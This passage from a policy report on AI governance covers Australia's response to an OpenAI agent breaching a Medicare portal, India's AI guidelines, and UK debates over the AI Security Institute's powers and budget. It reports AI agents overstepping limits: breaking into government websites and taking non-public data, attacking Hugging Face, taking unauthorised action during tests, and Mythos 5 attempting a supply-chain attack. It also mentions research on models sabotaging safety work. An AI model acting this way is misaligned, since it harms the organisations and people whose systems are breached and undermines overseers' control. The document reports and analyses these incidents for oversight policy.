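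Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until the following afternoon. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the minister for government services tabled in parliament in November.

| Body | When it learned | Part in the response |
|---|---|---|
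| Services Australia | Emailed on 10 September, noticed on 11 September | Confirmed the weakness by 15 September and began repairs |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September | Helped with the forensic investigation |
| National Cyber Security Coordinator | About 19 September | Usually coordinates the government's response to major cyber incidents |
| Prime minister's office | About 19 September | Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and set up a taskforce |
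| AI Safety Institute | About 19 September | None apparent in the investigation |
| Privacy commissioner | Not known | None apparent |
| Health department | Not known | None apparent; Services Australia ran the portal |

Services Australia led the response at first because it ran the portal. Once the prime minister's office knew about the incident, the centre of government took over. Albanese ordered a rapid review, and his department published the review's recommendations. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, asked for the data to move from the old portal to the government's better-protected site. This was a typical response to a cyber incident, where the agency that owns the system repairs it and calls in the signals directorate.

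That procedure was less suited to finding out why OpenAI's agent had behaved as it did and whether the next one would do the same. The AI Safety Institute was the obvious part of government to ask, but it only heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The delay probably did little harm, because the breach was already three months old and the institute could not have made OpenAI hand over its records, but it could have mattered a great deal if the agent had still been active.

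### Why no regulator took the case

The privacy commissioner enforces the Privacy Act 1988, which requires an organisation to report a breach of personal information to the commissioner and the people affected if it is likely to cause serious harm. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that the report must describe the breach, the information involved and what people should do about it. This duty probably never arose for the portal, because its files held totals and internal material, and the scheme does not cover a break-in to a government server that involves no personal information.

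The police did not investigate either. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister, the signals directorate and a parliamentary inquiry knew of the breach by then, but apparently none of them had referred it to the police. They may have doubted that a criminal case would succeed. According to an ABC News report summarised in ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), neither experts nor the government were sure whether existing computer-crime laws covered AI agents.

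Ministers had also reassured the public too soon. In September Marles said the agents' dealings with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. ABC News then reported that agents had spent almost a week trying different ways to get Australian health data, though investigators found no sign that they had taken non-public data from the statistics agency. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

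On that day Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney. He began with an apology, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A scheme that leaves responsibility with regulators works only if they find out what has happened, and in this case only the company at fault knew.

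OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on computing to look for similar incidents. At that rate, it would spend an amount equal to the Australian institute's founding budget in about 40 days.

### Australia adds a regulator

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator, eleven months after the National AI Plan had relied on existing regulators. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and use, and report incidents rapidly. The regulator could impose significant penalties. Ministers plan to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027.

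Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, described a proposed offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. The offence would not require proof of what an AI agent intended. But several recommendations only ask officials to consider a measure, such as compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. Accepting that recommendation did not place companies under a new duty to report breaches.

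The review also gave agencies until the end of 2026 to report how AI might affect national crisis plans. The National AI Plan had already promised to consider how AI harms fitted into the government's crisis framework, so that everyone's role would be clear. In the eleven months between the two documents, an AI agent broke into a government portal, and a company's warning went through a public inbox.

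Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments of models. Its position would then be much stronger than in June, because developers would have to give it access and a regulator could act on what it found. This would also answer The Strategist's objection that nobody was responsible for general-purpose AI. The review asked the institute to consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society asked where the testers would come from.

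The TGA and the other existing regulators gain less, because developers would owe their legal duties to the new regulator. The government has not yet said whether the institute could pass confidential test results to a medical or financial regulator. Further details of the standards were due by the end of 2026.

### India's guidelines

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, had drafted them. The committee concluded, as the Australian government did a month later, that existing laws could deal with many AI risks and that the country did not yet need a separate AI law. For example, using a deepfake to impersonate someone may already break information technology and criminal law.

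The committee also gave an example of a law that might have a gap. India bans tests for the sex of a foetus because some families use them to abort girls. Software that reads medical scans might also reveal the sex, so the committee wanted officials to review the ban with AI in mind. The Australian institute is meant to give this kind of warning, while in India a drafting committee gave it before the new bodies had begun work.

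The guidelines propose an AI Governance Group, a small permanent body that would bring together ministries, regulators and government advisers to coordinate policy. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The IndiaAI Safety Institute would do research, develop tests, draft standards and help others assess risks. Sector regulators would continue to enforce the law in their fields. These regulators include the Reserve Bank of India for banking, the Securities and Exchange Board of India for financial markets and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India.

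| Role | Body | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | AI Governance Group | Coordinates national policy on AI |
| Decides | Ministries and parliament | Make and amend rules and laws |
| Advises | Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Gives the Governance Group expert advice |
| Advises | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Researches risks, develops tests and drafts standards |
| Enforces | Reserve Bank, Securities and Exchange Board, Telecom Regulatory Authority and other sector regulators | Apply existing law in their own fields |
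| Enforces | Data Protection Board | Penalises breaches of data protection law as its duties take effect |

India's AI safety institute is a network of universities and research bodies, with no large central laboratory like Britain's. The IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that funds it, chose projects by competition. In the first round, IIT Jodhpur worked on removing the effects of selected training data from a model, the National Institute of Technology in Raipur on bias in healthcare systems, and Civic Data Labs, a non-profit, on tools for auditing algorithms.

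This arrangement gives the government access to people it could not easily hire, and researchers in several cities can study AI in languages that Californian developers do little testing in. It is less useful to a regulator with an urgent question, because professors have students to teach and papers to finish, and may know nothing about the regulator's industry. Someone at the centre has to know which university can help and persuade it to drop other work.

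The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, meant for learning about harms, not for punishing whoever reports them. It would add to a rule that CERT-In, India's cyber security response agency, has had since 2022, which requires companies and government bodies to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them. Services Australia took five days to tell the signals directorate about OpenAI's email, though its staff spent most of that time checking whether the weakness was real.

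### Lending by algorithm under the Reserve Bank

A borrower in India can apply for a small loan on a phone and get an answer within minutes. The company behind the app often finds customers for a separate lender, either a bank or a non-bank finance company, and may also supply the software that scores them. The Reserve Bank of India has broad authority over lenders but no general authority over app companies.

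Its digital lending rules, consolidated in May 2025, therefore make the lender responsible for the app. The lender must check the app company before working with it and must assess each borrower's finances in a way that it can audit later. It must disclose the full cost of the loan, and the app may not access the borrower's contacts or call records. If the lender does not resolve a complaint within 30 days, the borrower can take it to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman.

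The Reserve Bank can also stop a lender from making new loans. In October 2024 it barred four non-bank lenders from doing so, mainly because of the interest rates they charged, and lifted the restrictions over the following months once they had made changes. The dispute was not about software, but the same regulator would handle a case where a lender could not explain its scoring model.

A lending app's software might mark down applicants from poorer districts and so exclude many low-caste borrowers who would have repaid. Those borrowers would see only a refusal. In August 2024 the Reserve Bank of India proposed that lenders validate their credit models and be able to show that the results are consistent, unbiased and explainable. Under such a rule, its inspectors could demand the tests from the lender. If an outside developer had built the model, the lender might not have them, and the inspectors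 might want the institute's network to examine the software.

The Reserve Bank of India may need the institute less than most regulators do. In December 2024 it appointed its own committee on AI, chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay. The committee surveyed 612 financial firms and found that only about a fifth were using or developing AI. It proposed seven principles, which the national guidelines then adapted for the whole economy. The bank was therefore contributing expertise to the government some time before the institute could offer the bank any.

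### Asking for help and forcing a decision

In both countries, a regulator that lacks expertise can ask for help. In Australia it would approach one institute inside the industry department, whose plan promises independent advice to regulators. In India it could turn to a network of universities and, if it belongs to the Governance Group, raise its questions at a regular meeting. Neither policy entitles the regulator to an answer or sets a deadline like the EU AI Office's 30 days.

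Neither institute can make a regulator act. If the Indian institute found bias in lending software and the Reserve Bank disagreed, the institute could raise the issue in the Governance Group. The group's other members could press the bank to reconsider, but the group coordinates policy and cannot decide the bank's cases. The central government can legally direct the Reserve Bank in the public interest after consulting its governor. Governments have avoided formally using this power because doing so would openly attack the bank's independence, and they are unlikely to use it over a credit-scoring model.

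Australian ministers have a narrower power over the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates financial services. They can direct it on its policies and priorities but not on a particular case. A minister who took the institute's advice could tell the commission to make AI lending a priority, but not to pursue a bank the institute was worried about. The planned AI safety regulator would not change this, because it would have powers over frontier AI companies but not over other regulators.

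An institute that a regulator ignores can still publish its findings. The Australian institute has promised to publish research, but its staff are officials in a minister's department. A professor in the Indian institute's network may find it easier to publish findings that embarrass a regulator, unless the grant agreement restricts publication.

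## Should the UK institute become a regulator?

Australia plans to back its institute's tests with a new regulator. Britain has debated a similar step since 2024 without taking it. Ministers ruled out regulation when they founded the AI Security Institute, and their critics mostly object that this left nobody with power over developers. The dispute is also about legitimacy, because a small group of experts decides which AI dangers the state looks for, and few people outside government can make the group reconsider.

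### Where the institute's authority comes from

Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the institute opened, argued in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (October 2023) that developers should not assess their own work and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He said only nation states had "the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". He also refused to rush into regulation, asking how the government could write sensible laws about something it did not yet fully understand.

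Sunak gave a good reason for a public body to do the testing, but a weaker one for letting this body choose what to test for. The institute gets its authority from ministers, who answer to Parliament, and in 2025 one of them steered it away from bias. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy that comes from giving people a say in decisions and legitimacy that comes from solving their problems. The institute does better on the second, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But a woman refused a loan by a faulty model had no say when the minister dropped bias, and nobody has to give her an explanation.

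Regulators are easier to challenge than the institute. A firm that the FCA or Ofcom fines can challenge the decision in the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court. In practice such rights mostly help companies, which can afford lawyers, so giving the institute legal powers would not by itself give the woman a hearing.

Reformers therefore have to satisfy several conflicting demands. A law should set the body's powers, so that a minister cannot change them by announcement. Its staff need to understand both the models and the settings where people use them. It should be independent of the developers it tests, and of ministers who may want investment or a trade deal from the same companies. People must also be able to challenge its decisions, which gets harder the further the body is from ministers, because voters cannot remove a panel of scientists as they can a government.

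### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The institute's work depends on other people's permission. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026, after letting American bodies test it but not the British institute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. Henry de Zoete, one of its directors, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. He pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

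On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the reason was "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

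The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision. Kanishka Narayan, the AI safety minister, had lobbied for this and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped the talks. A day later he announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

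Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had gone without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, a gap of about 40 days. It is not certain that the White House caused the interruption. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the American request led Anthropic to stop the review, whereas Mint reports only that the company appeared to have followed the request.

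On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two smaller versions of GPT-6. If a British law had already let officials demand models before they went on sale there, each company would have had to refuse the White House or keep its new models out of Britain until the American review ended. The legal duty might have given them a respectable reason to refuse, because the White House had only made a request.

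But the White House could have responded with stronger measures. Earlier in the year the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, and by July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A British law would also have given the UK little leverage over Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had no British sales of it to lose. Powers that depend on access to the British market are weakest for models that developers hold back as too dangerous, which are the ones the institute has most reason to examine.

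### What the reformers propose

The reformers agree that voluntary access is too weak a foundation, but disagree about who should hold the legal powers.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed an independent technical institute with a basis in law and no regulatory role, a position the think tank had worked out with people from industry, universities and civil society. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, proposed turning the AI Security Institute itself into the regulator.

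In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for testing in real settings alongside sector regulators, and for legal powers to compel access to models and block their release. By July 2026 it wanted a dedicated regulator that could also set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator.

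| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who could compel developers | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | Government policy | Nobody | Ministers or developers can each stop part of the work |
| Tony Blair Institute | Act of Parliament | Ministers for a time, or a later regulator | Enforcement left for later |
| ControlAI | Act of Parliament | The AI Security Institute | The same body would test models, license them and defend its licences |
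| Ada Lovelace Institute | Act of Parliament | A new regulator | Must compete with the AI Security Institute for scarce staff |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Act of Parliament | A single AI regulator | Must learn the business of every sector |

Ministers say they will regulate further if needed. In May 2026 Narayan told MPs that the government was relying on the institute, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. By that last phrase he meant that sector regulators such as the FCA and the MHRA would continue to regulate the organisations that use AI.

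The Tony Blair Institute compared the AI Security Institute with Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which sets measurement standards but is not a regulator. It warned that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was also supposed to become independent but never did, which made it less effective. It considered the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data, a better model. She is independent of the health department by law, and the data protection regulator holds the enforcement powers.

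Under that plan, Parliament would have set the institute's tasks, so a minister could not have dropped the study of bias from its work by giving a speech. The paper also cautioned against framing the institute's role only in terms of national security, five months before ministers put the word "security" in its name. But it called for "limited political control", which creates a problem of accountability. If the scientists ignored a danger that worried most voters, ministers could do little about it, and neither could anyone else without a right of appeal.

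ControlAI proposed a much larger change, with three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train any model using more than 10²⁵ calculations in total, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Data centres and cloud companies would need another if their computers could do more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Companies building products on a licensed model would need the third kind, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

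A data centre at the second threshold would need more than three years of continuous work to reach the first one, so the rule would cover many operators that could not train a frontier model alone. That may be deliberate, since a developer could otherwise split the work between several smaller sites, but it would give a body of researchers many sites to inspect. ControlAI would also ban the use of AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Anthropic's models already lead some of its research tasks, so the regulator's first dispute would probably be with a leading developer over its ordinary practice.

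Still, ControlAI has a serious argument about the burden of proof. Today the institute's staff have to find a fault, often in a few weeks and with whatever access the company allows. Under a licence, the developer would have to show that its model was safe before training it. Anyone who takes seriously the institute directors' doubts about current safety techniques has a reason to make the company prove safety, and to give the regulator's job to the institute, whose staff already understand the models, instead of spending years building another body.

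ControlAI paid less attention to the new regulator's independence and to appeals against its decisions. It called the regulator independent but placed it under the science ministry, which the government has since abolished, and did not say how a developer could contest a shutdown.

A single regulator would give people one place to complain and replace several sets of rules with one. The government's 2021 AI strategy listed inconsistent treatment across sectors and overlapping responsibilities as drawbacks of its sector-based approach, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Some uses of AI, such as educational software, have no regulator. But the medicines regulator, the MHRA, already knows how to recognise a dangerous infusion pump, and a new AI regulator would have to learn this or keep asking. Boundary disputes would also continue, because both regulators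 would have a claim to a faulty scanner.

### Why a tested model can become an unsafe product

The Ada Lovelace Institute's oldest criticism is that testing a model does not show that a product built on it is safe. A test result applies to one version of the model under the conditions the testers chose, and a company that builds on the model may later switch to a newer version. A product can also be safe even though its model failed a test, because the product's filters catch the problem.

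How people use a model's answers also matters. Suppose a tool that ranks patients' messages recognises 19 of every 20 urgent ones. A patient whose urgent message it misses waits a few hours if a nurse reads every message by the evening, but may wait a week if staff read only the messages at the top. The model and its score are the same in both practices, so someone has to watch the tool in use to find the difference. The Care Quality Commission knows more about doing that than any AI laboratory.

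The Tony Blair Institute accepted the point, writing that "AI safety is not an isolated model property". It concluded that a law should also require monitoring and incident reports after release, and that the AI Security Institute could design the methods while others collected the information. Defenders of the AI Security Institute can fairly reply that it never offered to certify products, and that some dangers do come from the model itself.

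If the institute also tested hospital software, credit scorers and tutoring apps in use, its researchers would soon have no time for frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri called technical staff its most critical asset and warned against overstretching them. They suggested that the institute set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure and help private testing firms become trusted providers, certified by the UK Accreditation Service. That would multiply the number of testers, but, as with company audits, firms that depend on clients' fees would have a reason not to upset those clients.

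Another solution, from the Tony Blair Institute, was to let sector regulators use the access and tools that the AI Security Institute already had. It wanted the law to give the AI Security Institute a mandate to share relevant information with regulators while protecting trade secrets. If the MHRA suspected a problem with the model inside a skin-cancer app, it could then ask people who had tested that model and expect an answer.

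### Would developers still talk to a regulator?

Supporters of the current arrangement argue that developers cooperate because the institute cannot penalise them. Companies would be more hesitant to hand over a model with its safeguards removed if the testers could use the results to fine them. The Tony Blair Institute wanted to keep the AI Security Institute out of regulation mainly because it thought enforcement would undermine the safety body's trusted position.

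A licensing role could also make the institute's scientists less frank. They can now publish a result along with its weaknesses, as they did when they reported that their simulated networks had no defenders. If each finding could decide whether a company may sell its product, lawyers would check every sentence, and admitting uncertainty might lose the institute a legal case. The institute would also have to admit its own mistake if a model it had licensed turned out to be dangerous.

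Oliver Ritchie took this objection seriously but still wanted regulation. He had worked on *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 study that proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), he argued for keeping the regulator and the institute separate, with strict limits on the information that passes between them. He noted that financial regulation had solved a similar problem decades ago, and that companies already trusted the institute not to pass their secrets to Ofcom or the competition regulator.

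He was equally worried about relying on companies' goodwill. Companies currently get a useful free service from the institute, and its report on Mythos advertised the model's abilities as much as its dangers. But voluntary access could fail as models become more dangerous and the government needs it most. Companies will have less reason to invite testers in, because a warning they ignored could be used against them in court.

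Ritchie also thought that regulating models could reduce total regulation. The government could ask a few developers to make their models harder to manipulate, instead of asking thousands of businesses that use the models and have no means of doing so. He compared rules for models to rules about seatbelts, which exist alongside rules about driving. He conceded that a British ban would not stop a pandemic that began with a model sold elsewhere, but it could keep a chatbot that starts sexual conversations with children out of British homes.

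His wall between the two bodies protects companies' candour by keeping the institute's findings from Ofcom, but Ofcom would then miss useful warnings. The Tony Blair Institute wanted regulators to receive that information, so the two proposals conflict on the point that matters most to sector regulators. Air safety suggests a compromise. When a plane crashes in Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for the cause and publishes recommendations without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. The UK institute could likewise tell every affected regulator what a model does wrong, but withhold the private emails and test records that would help to punish the developer. A regulator with the power to demand documents could collect its own evidence.

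Someone must also decide how much danger justifies blocking a release. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who would define "safe AI" as one of its five tests for any AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Accepting some danger in return for better medical research is a political choice. Medicines regulation is a precedent here too, because Parliament wrote the criteria of safety, quality and efficacy into law and the regulator's experts apply them to each drug.

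Public opinion gives some support to a new body. Ritchie cites a December 2025 poll in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator. The respondents did not have to weigh more protection against slower access to new models, but the result still weakens the idea that ministers stay out of regulation because voters want them to.

### The AI bill that has not arrived

Labour promised before the 2024 election to place binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. By that September, officials were drafting a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and to move the AI Security Institute out of direct ministerial control, according to press reports the Tony Blair Institute relied on. In August 2025 the government was still preparing to consult on a bill, and in 2026 Ritchie was still urging ministers to deliver it. Cavanaugh and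 Camilleri wrote that November that only legislation could give the institute the power to compel access.

Ministers turned instead to a bill they already had, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which works through existing regulators. It amends 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and hospitals, to protect their computer systems. According to Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill extends these rules to large data centres, which Ofcom and a minister would oversee jointly, and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate a supplier as "critical" if its failure could seriously disrupt one of these services.

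Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in September ministers were already considering going further, with powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the government would amend the Bill to deal with AI. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that he spoke of reporting serious incidents and near misses, reducing AI risks in essential services, and making sure that officials could properly review serious AI incidents. The institute, the NCSC and the culture and media department, which had inherited the Bill, would also work out how to contain rogue AI agents. The official press release was more cautious. It promised to explore stronger provisions and settle the details with Parliament and technical experts, according to HSF Kramer's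 *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government presented it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a much broader clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model.

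The two descriptions are compatible, because investigating incidents requires a power to inspect. Smith's stronger complaint was about scrutiny, since the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage and she expected peers to have only one real chance to debate it. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, but had far less time than an ordinary AI bill would have given them. Much of the detail would come in regulations, which Parliament can reject but not normally amend. The clause would give the government a legal basis that the institute lacks, and leave ministers wide discretion over how to use it.

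Smith also feared that regulation would slow British access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The difference is a rough guide to how many more releases developers might delay or withhold under stricter law. Data protection and online safety law also apply in Britain and the EU, so it is hard to say how many of the delays were due to AI rules.

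Other peers wanted to settle the institute's position in the same Bill. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the Bill covered only 12 infrastructure sectors and left out much of the economy. The government rejected a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

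### Who would hear about an incident

Under the Bill, an organisation would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both would go to the relevant regulator and the NCSC, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Digital and IT service companies would report to the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, and then warn affected customers. The article does not list the AI Security Institute among the recipients, so the institute would probably depend on the NCSC to pass on a report about a misbehaving model.

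Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's booking system, copies some files and leaves. The Bill would cover this because it extends reporting to serious security breaches that cause no immediate disruption. But the 24-hour reporting period starts only when the hospital becomes aware of the intrusion. In Australia's Medicare case, the developer found the breach first. If the same happened with the hospital, a duty on the hospital would produce no report, but a duty on the developer might, if the regulations define an "incident" widely enough and count the deadline from the day the developer's staff find out.

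Developers may soon have to report in the United States as well. The Trump administration's new AI task force said in October that they must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). A company that already reports a breach to the US government would find it hard to argue that reporting it to the UK government is too great a burden.

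The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes to the Bill on 7 December. If it becomes law with the October clause intact, ministers will for the first time have the power to make a frontier developer submit to inspection, and the institute's staff are the obvious people to do the technical work. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for a law on AI's dangers to human rights, but the Bill concerns attacks on computer systems and would not help a job applicant whom a model marks down for her surname.

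## Which sectors get attention and money

Britain's AI Security Institute pays little attention to some fields where AI can do harm, including hiring. This has more to do with the subjects it chooses than with the broad remits and small budgets of such institutes. It has more money than other bodies of its kind, and ministers have already narrowed its remit.

### Budgets and staff

DSIT (2025), the science department that then housed the institute, planned to give it £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". A Bloomberg opinion column carried by Mint in September 2026 mentioned an annual budget of about £66 million and £240 million that the government had granted in 2025. The £240 million is the total for the four later years, not extra money on top of the annual budget. The columnist put the technical staff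 at more than 100 and said many had taken a pay cut to join.

The American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV (2026). The gap in what the two can do is probably smaller, because the American centre can call on weapons scientists paid by the Energy Department. Still, it could not cover many more subjects with $10 million.

British regulators' budgets range from far above the institute's to far below it. The FCA planned to raise about £780 million in 2025/26 from the firms it regulates, and Ofcom's budget that year was more than £200 million. In recent years the MHRA has spent well over £100 million a year, the data protection regulator somewhat less than £100 million, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission about £17 million.

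These rounded totals are a poor guide to spending on AI, because none of them lists it separately. The FCA also supervises tens of thousands of firms, and Ofcom also manages radio frequencies and regulates the post. Much of the MHRA's income comes from fees that companies pay for particular services, so it can't simply move that money to work on chatbots. The institute, by contrast, spends nearly everything on advanced AI. Its budget is about three and a half times what the equality commission has for all its work, from wheelchair access to religious discrimination at work. When Peter Kyle moved the institute's focus away from bias in 2025, he left the subject largely to the commission, one of the country's poorest regulators.

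The Competition and Markets Authority has an 80-person data, technology and analytics unit, according to *AI regulation in the UK*, an early 2026 survey by the law firm Bird & Bird. The unit is close in size to the institute's technical team, although it does not work only on AI.

### New money in the 2026 Budget

In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute to test AI systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say which years the money covered. If the institute spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise from £60 million a year to £100 million.

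*Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, puts the government's whole AI package at more than £700 million, including more than £415 million for security. Besides the institute's share, the security money included £165 million for defences against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million for AI-based cyber defence. Healey also gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

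In its October announcement, the Treasury listed money to encourage people to use AI in their fields, but none for sector regulators. The NHS already uses AI to help analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, about a third of the total. Healey added a £15 million prize, whose first award is for health, and £60 million for a scheme to buy new AI products, partly for health and care. If the scheme works, the MHRA will have more software to check.

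Employment also received some money. The AI Economics Institute, a government-backed research body, will get £23 million over three years to study how AI affects productivity, jobs and living standards. Its economists may be able to tell ministers how many junior accountants are losing work, but they are unlikely to find out why one firm's software keeps rejecting applicants from a particular area.

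Companies influenced where the money went. techUK had asked for a bigger budget for the AI Security Institute and counted the £120 million as a win. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. OpenAI also gave £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended. By February 2026, the project had more than £27 million from OpenAI, Microsoft and other backers for about 60 studies, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This research is useful, but a company that sells hiring software has little reason to pay for a study that might show that its product discriminates, so private money tends to widen the gap between subjects.

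### A count of the institute's publications

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published 48 blog posts between 4 December 2025 and 26 October 2026. The table counts each post once, under the main subject of its title and summary. Posts that mainly announce a plan, grant, partnership or meeting count as institutional news. Posts about how to run tests count as methods only if the method would suit any subject.

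| Main subject | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI that misbehaves or escapes oversight | 12 | Whether models would sabotage AI safety research |
| Institutional news | 11 | An agreement with the Australian institute |
| Hacking and cyber defence | 9 | GPT-5.5's performance in simulated attacks |
| Testing methods and tools | 6 | When to stop running a test |
| Crime, and ways around safeguards | 3 | Help with fraud and cybercrime |
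| Influence on people | 3 | Whether AI systems admit to being AI |
| Biology and chemistry | 2 | Keeping dangerous data out of a model's training |
| Work and the general use of AI | 2 | Productivity at common office tasks |

Of the 31 posts that are not about news or general methods, 26 are about security in a broad sense. Some posts could go in a different row, such as a test of whether an agent can break out of a sealed environment, which is about hacking as much as misbehaviour. Moving that post would not change the figure of 26.

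The count has other weaknesses. A short notice counts as much as a year's research. The institute keeps much of its work on weapons private, so two posts on biology don't show how much biology its staff do. AISI also lists research papers separately from the blog. The post on its trends report counts as news, although the report contained the survey on emotional support from chatbots.

Incidents also influenced which topics the institute worked on. During a routine cyber test, AI agents run by the institute took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident, then an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that others will install. Few people would have wanted it to delay that work to study AI in schools.

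### Fields with one post or none

One post was devoted to employment and described a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit. The study measured how much AI raised workers' output and did not cover AI in hiring, monitoring or dismissal. No post was mainly about education, housing, welfare, health care, consumer credit or police use of AI.

When the AI Security Institute explained its new societal resilience team in the summer of 2025, it wrote that chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm and that schools were struggling with tools that undermined learning. It was also concerned about faulty AI advice to people who run critical infrastructure. The closest follow-up on its blog is a study of 177,000 tools that AI agents use, which shows what tasks the agents are doing. The study could give an early sign of where to look, but the institute would need a different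 one to find out whether pupils are learning less.

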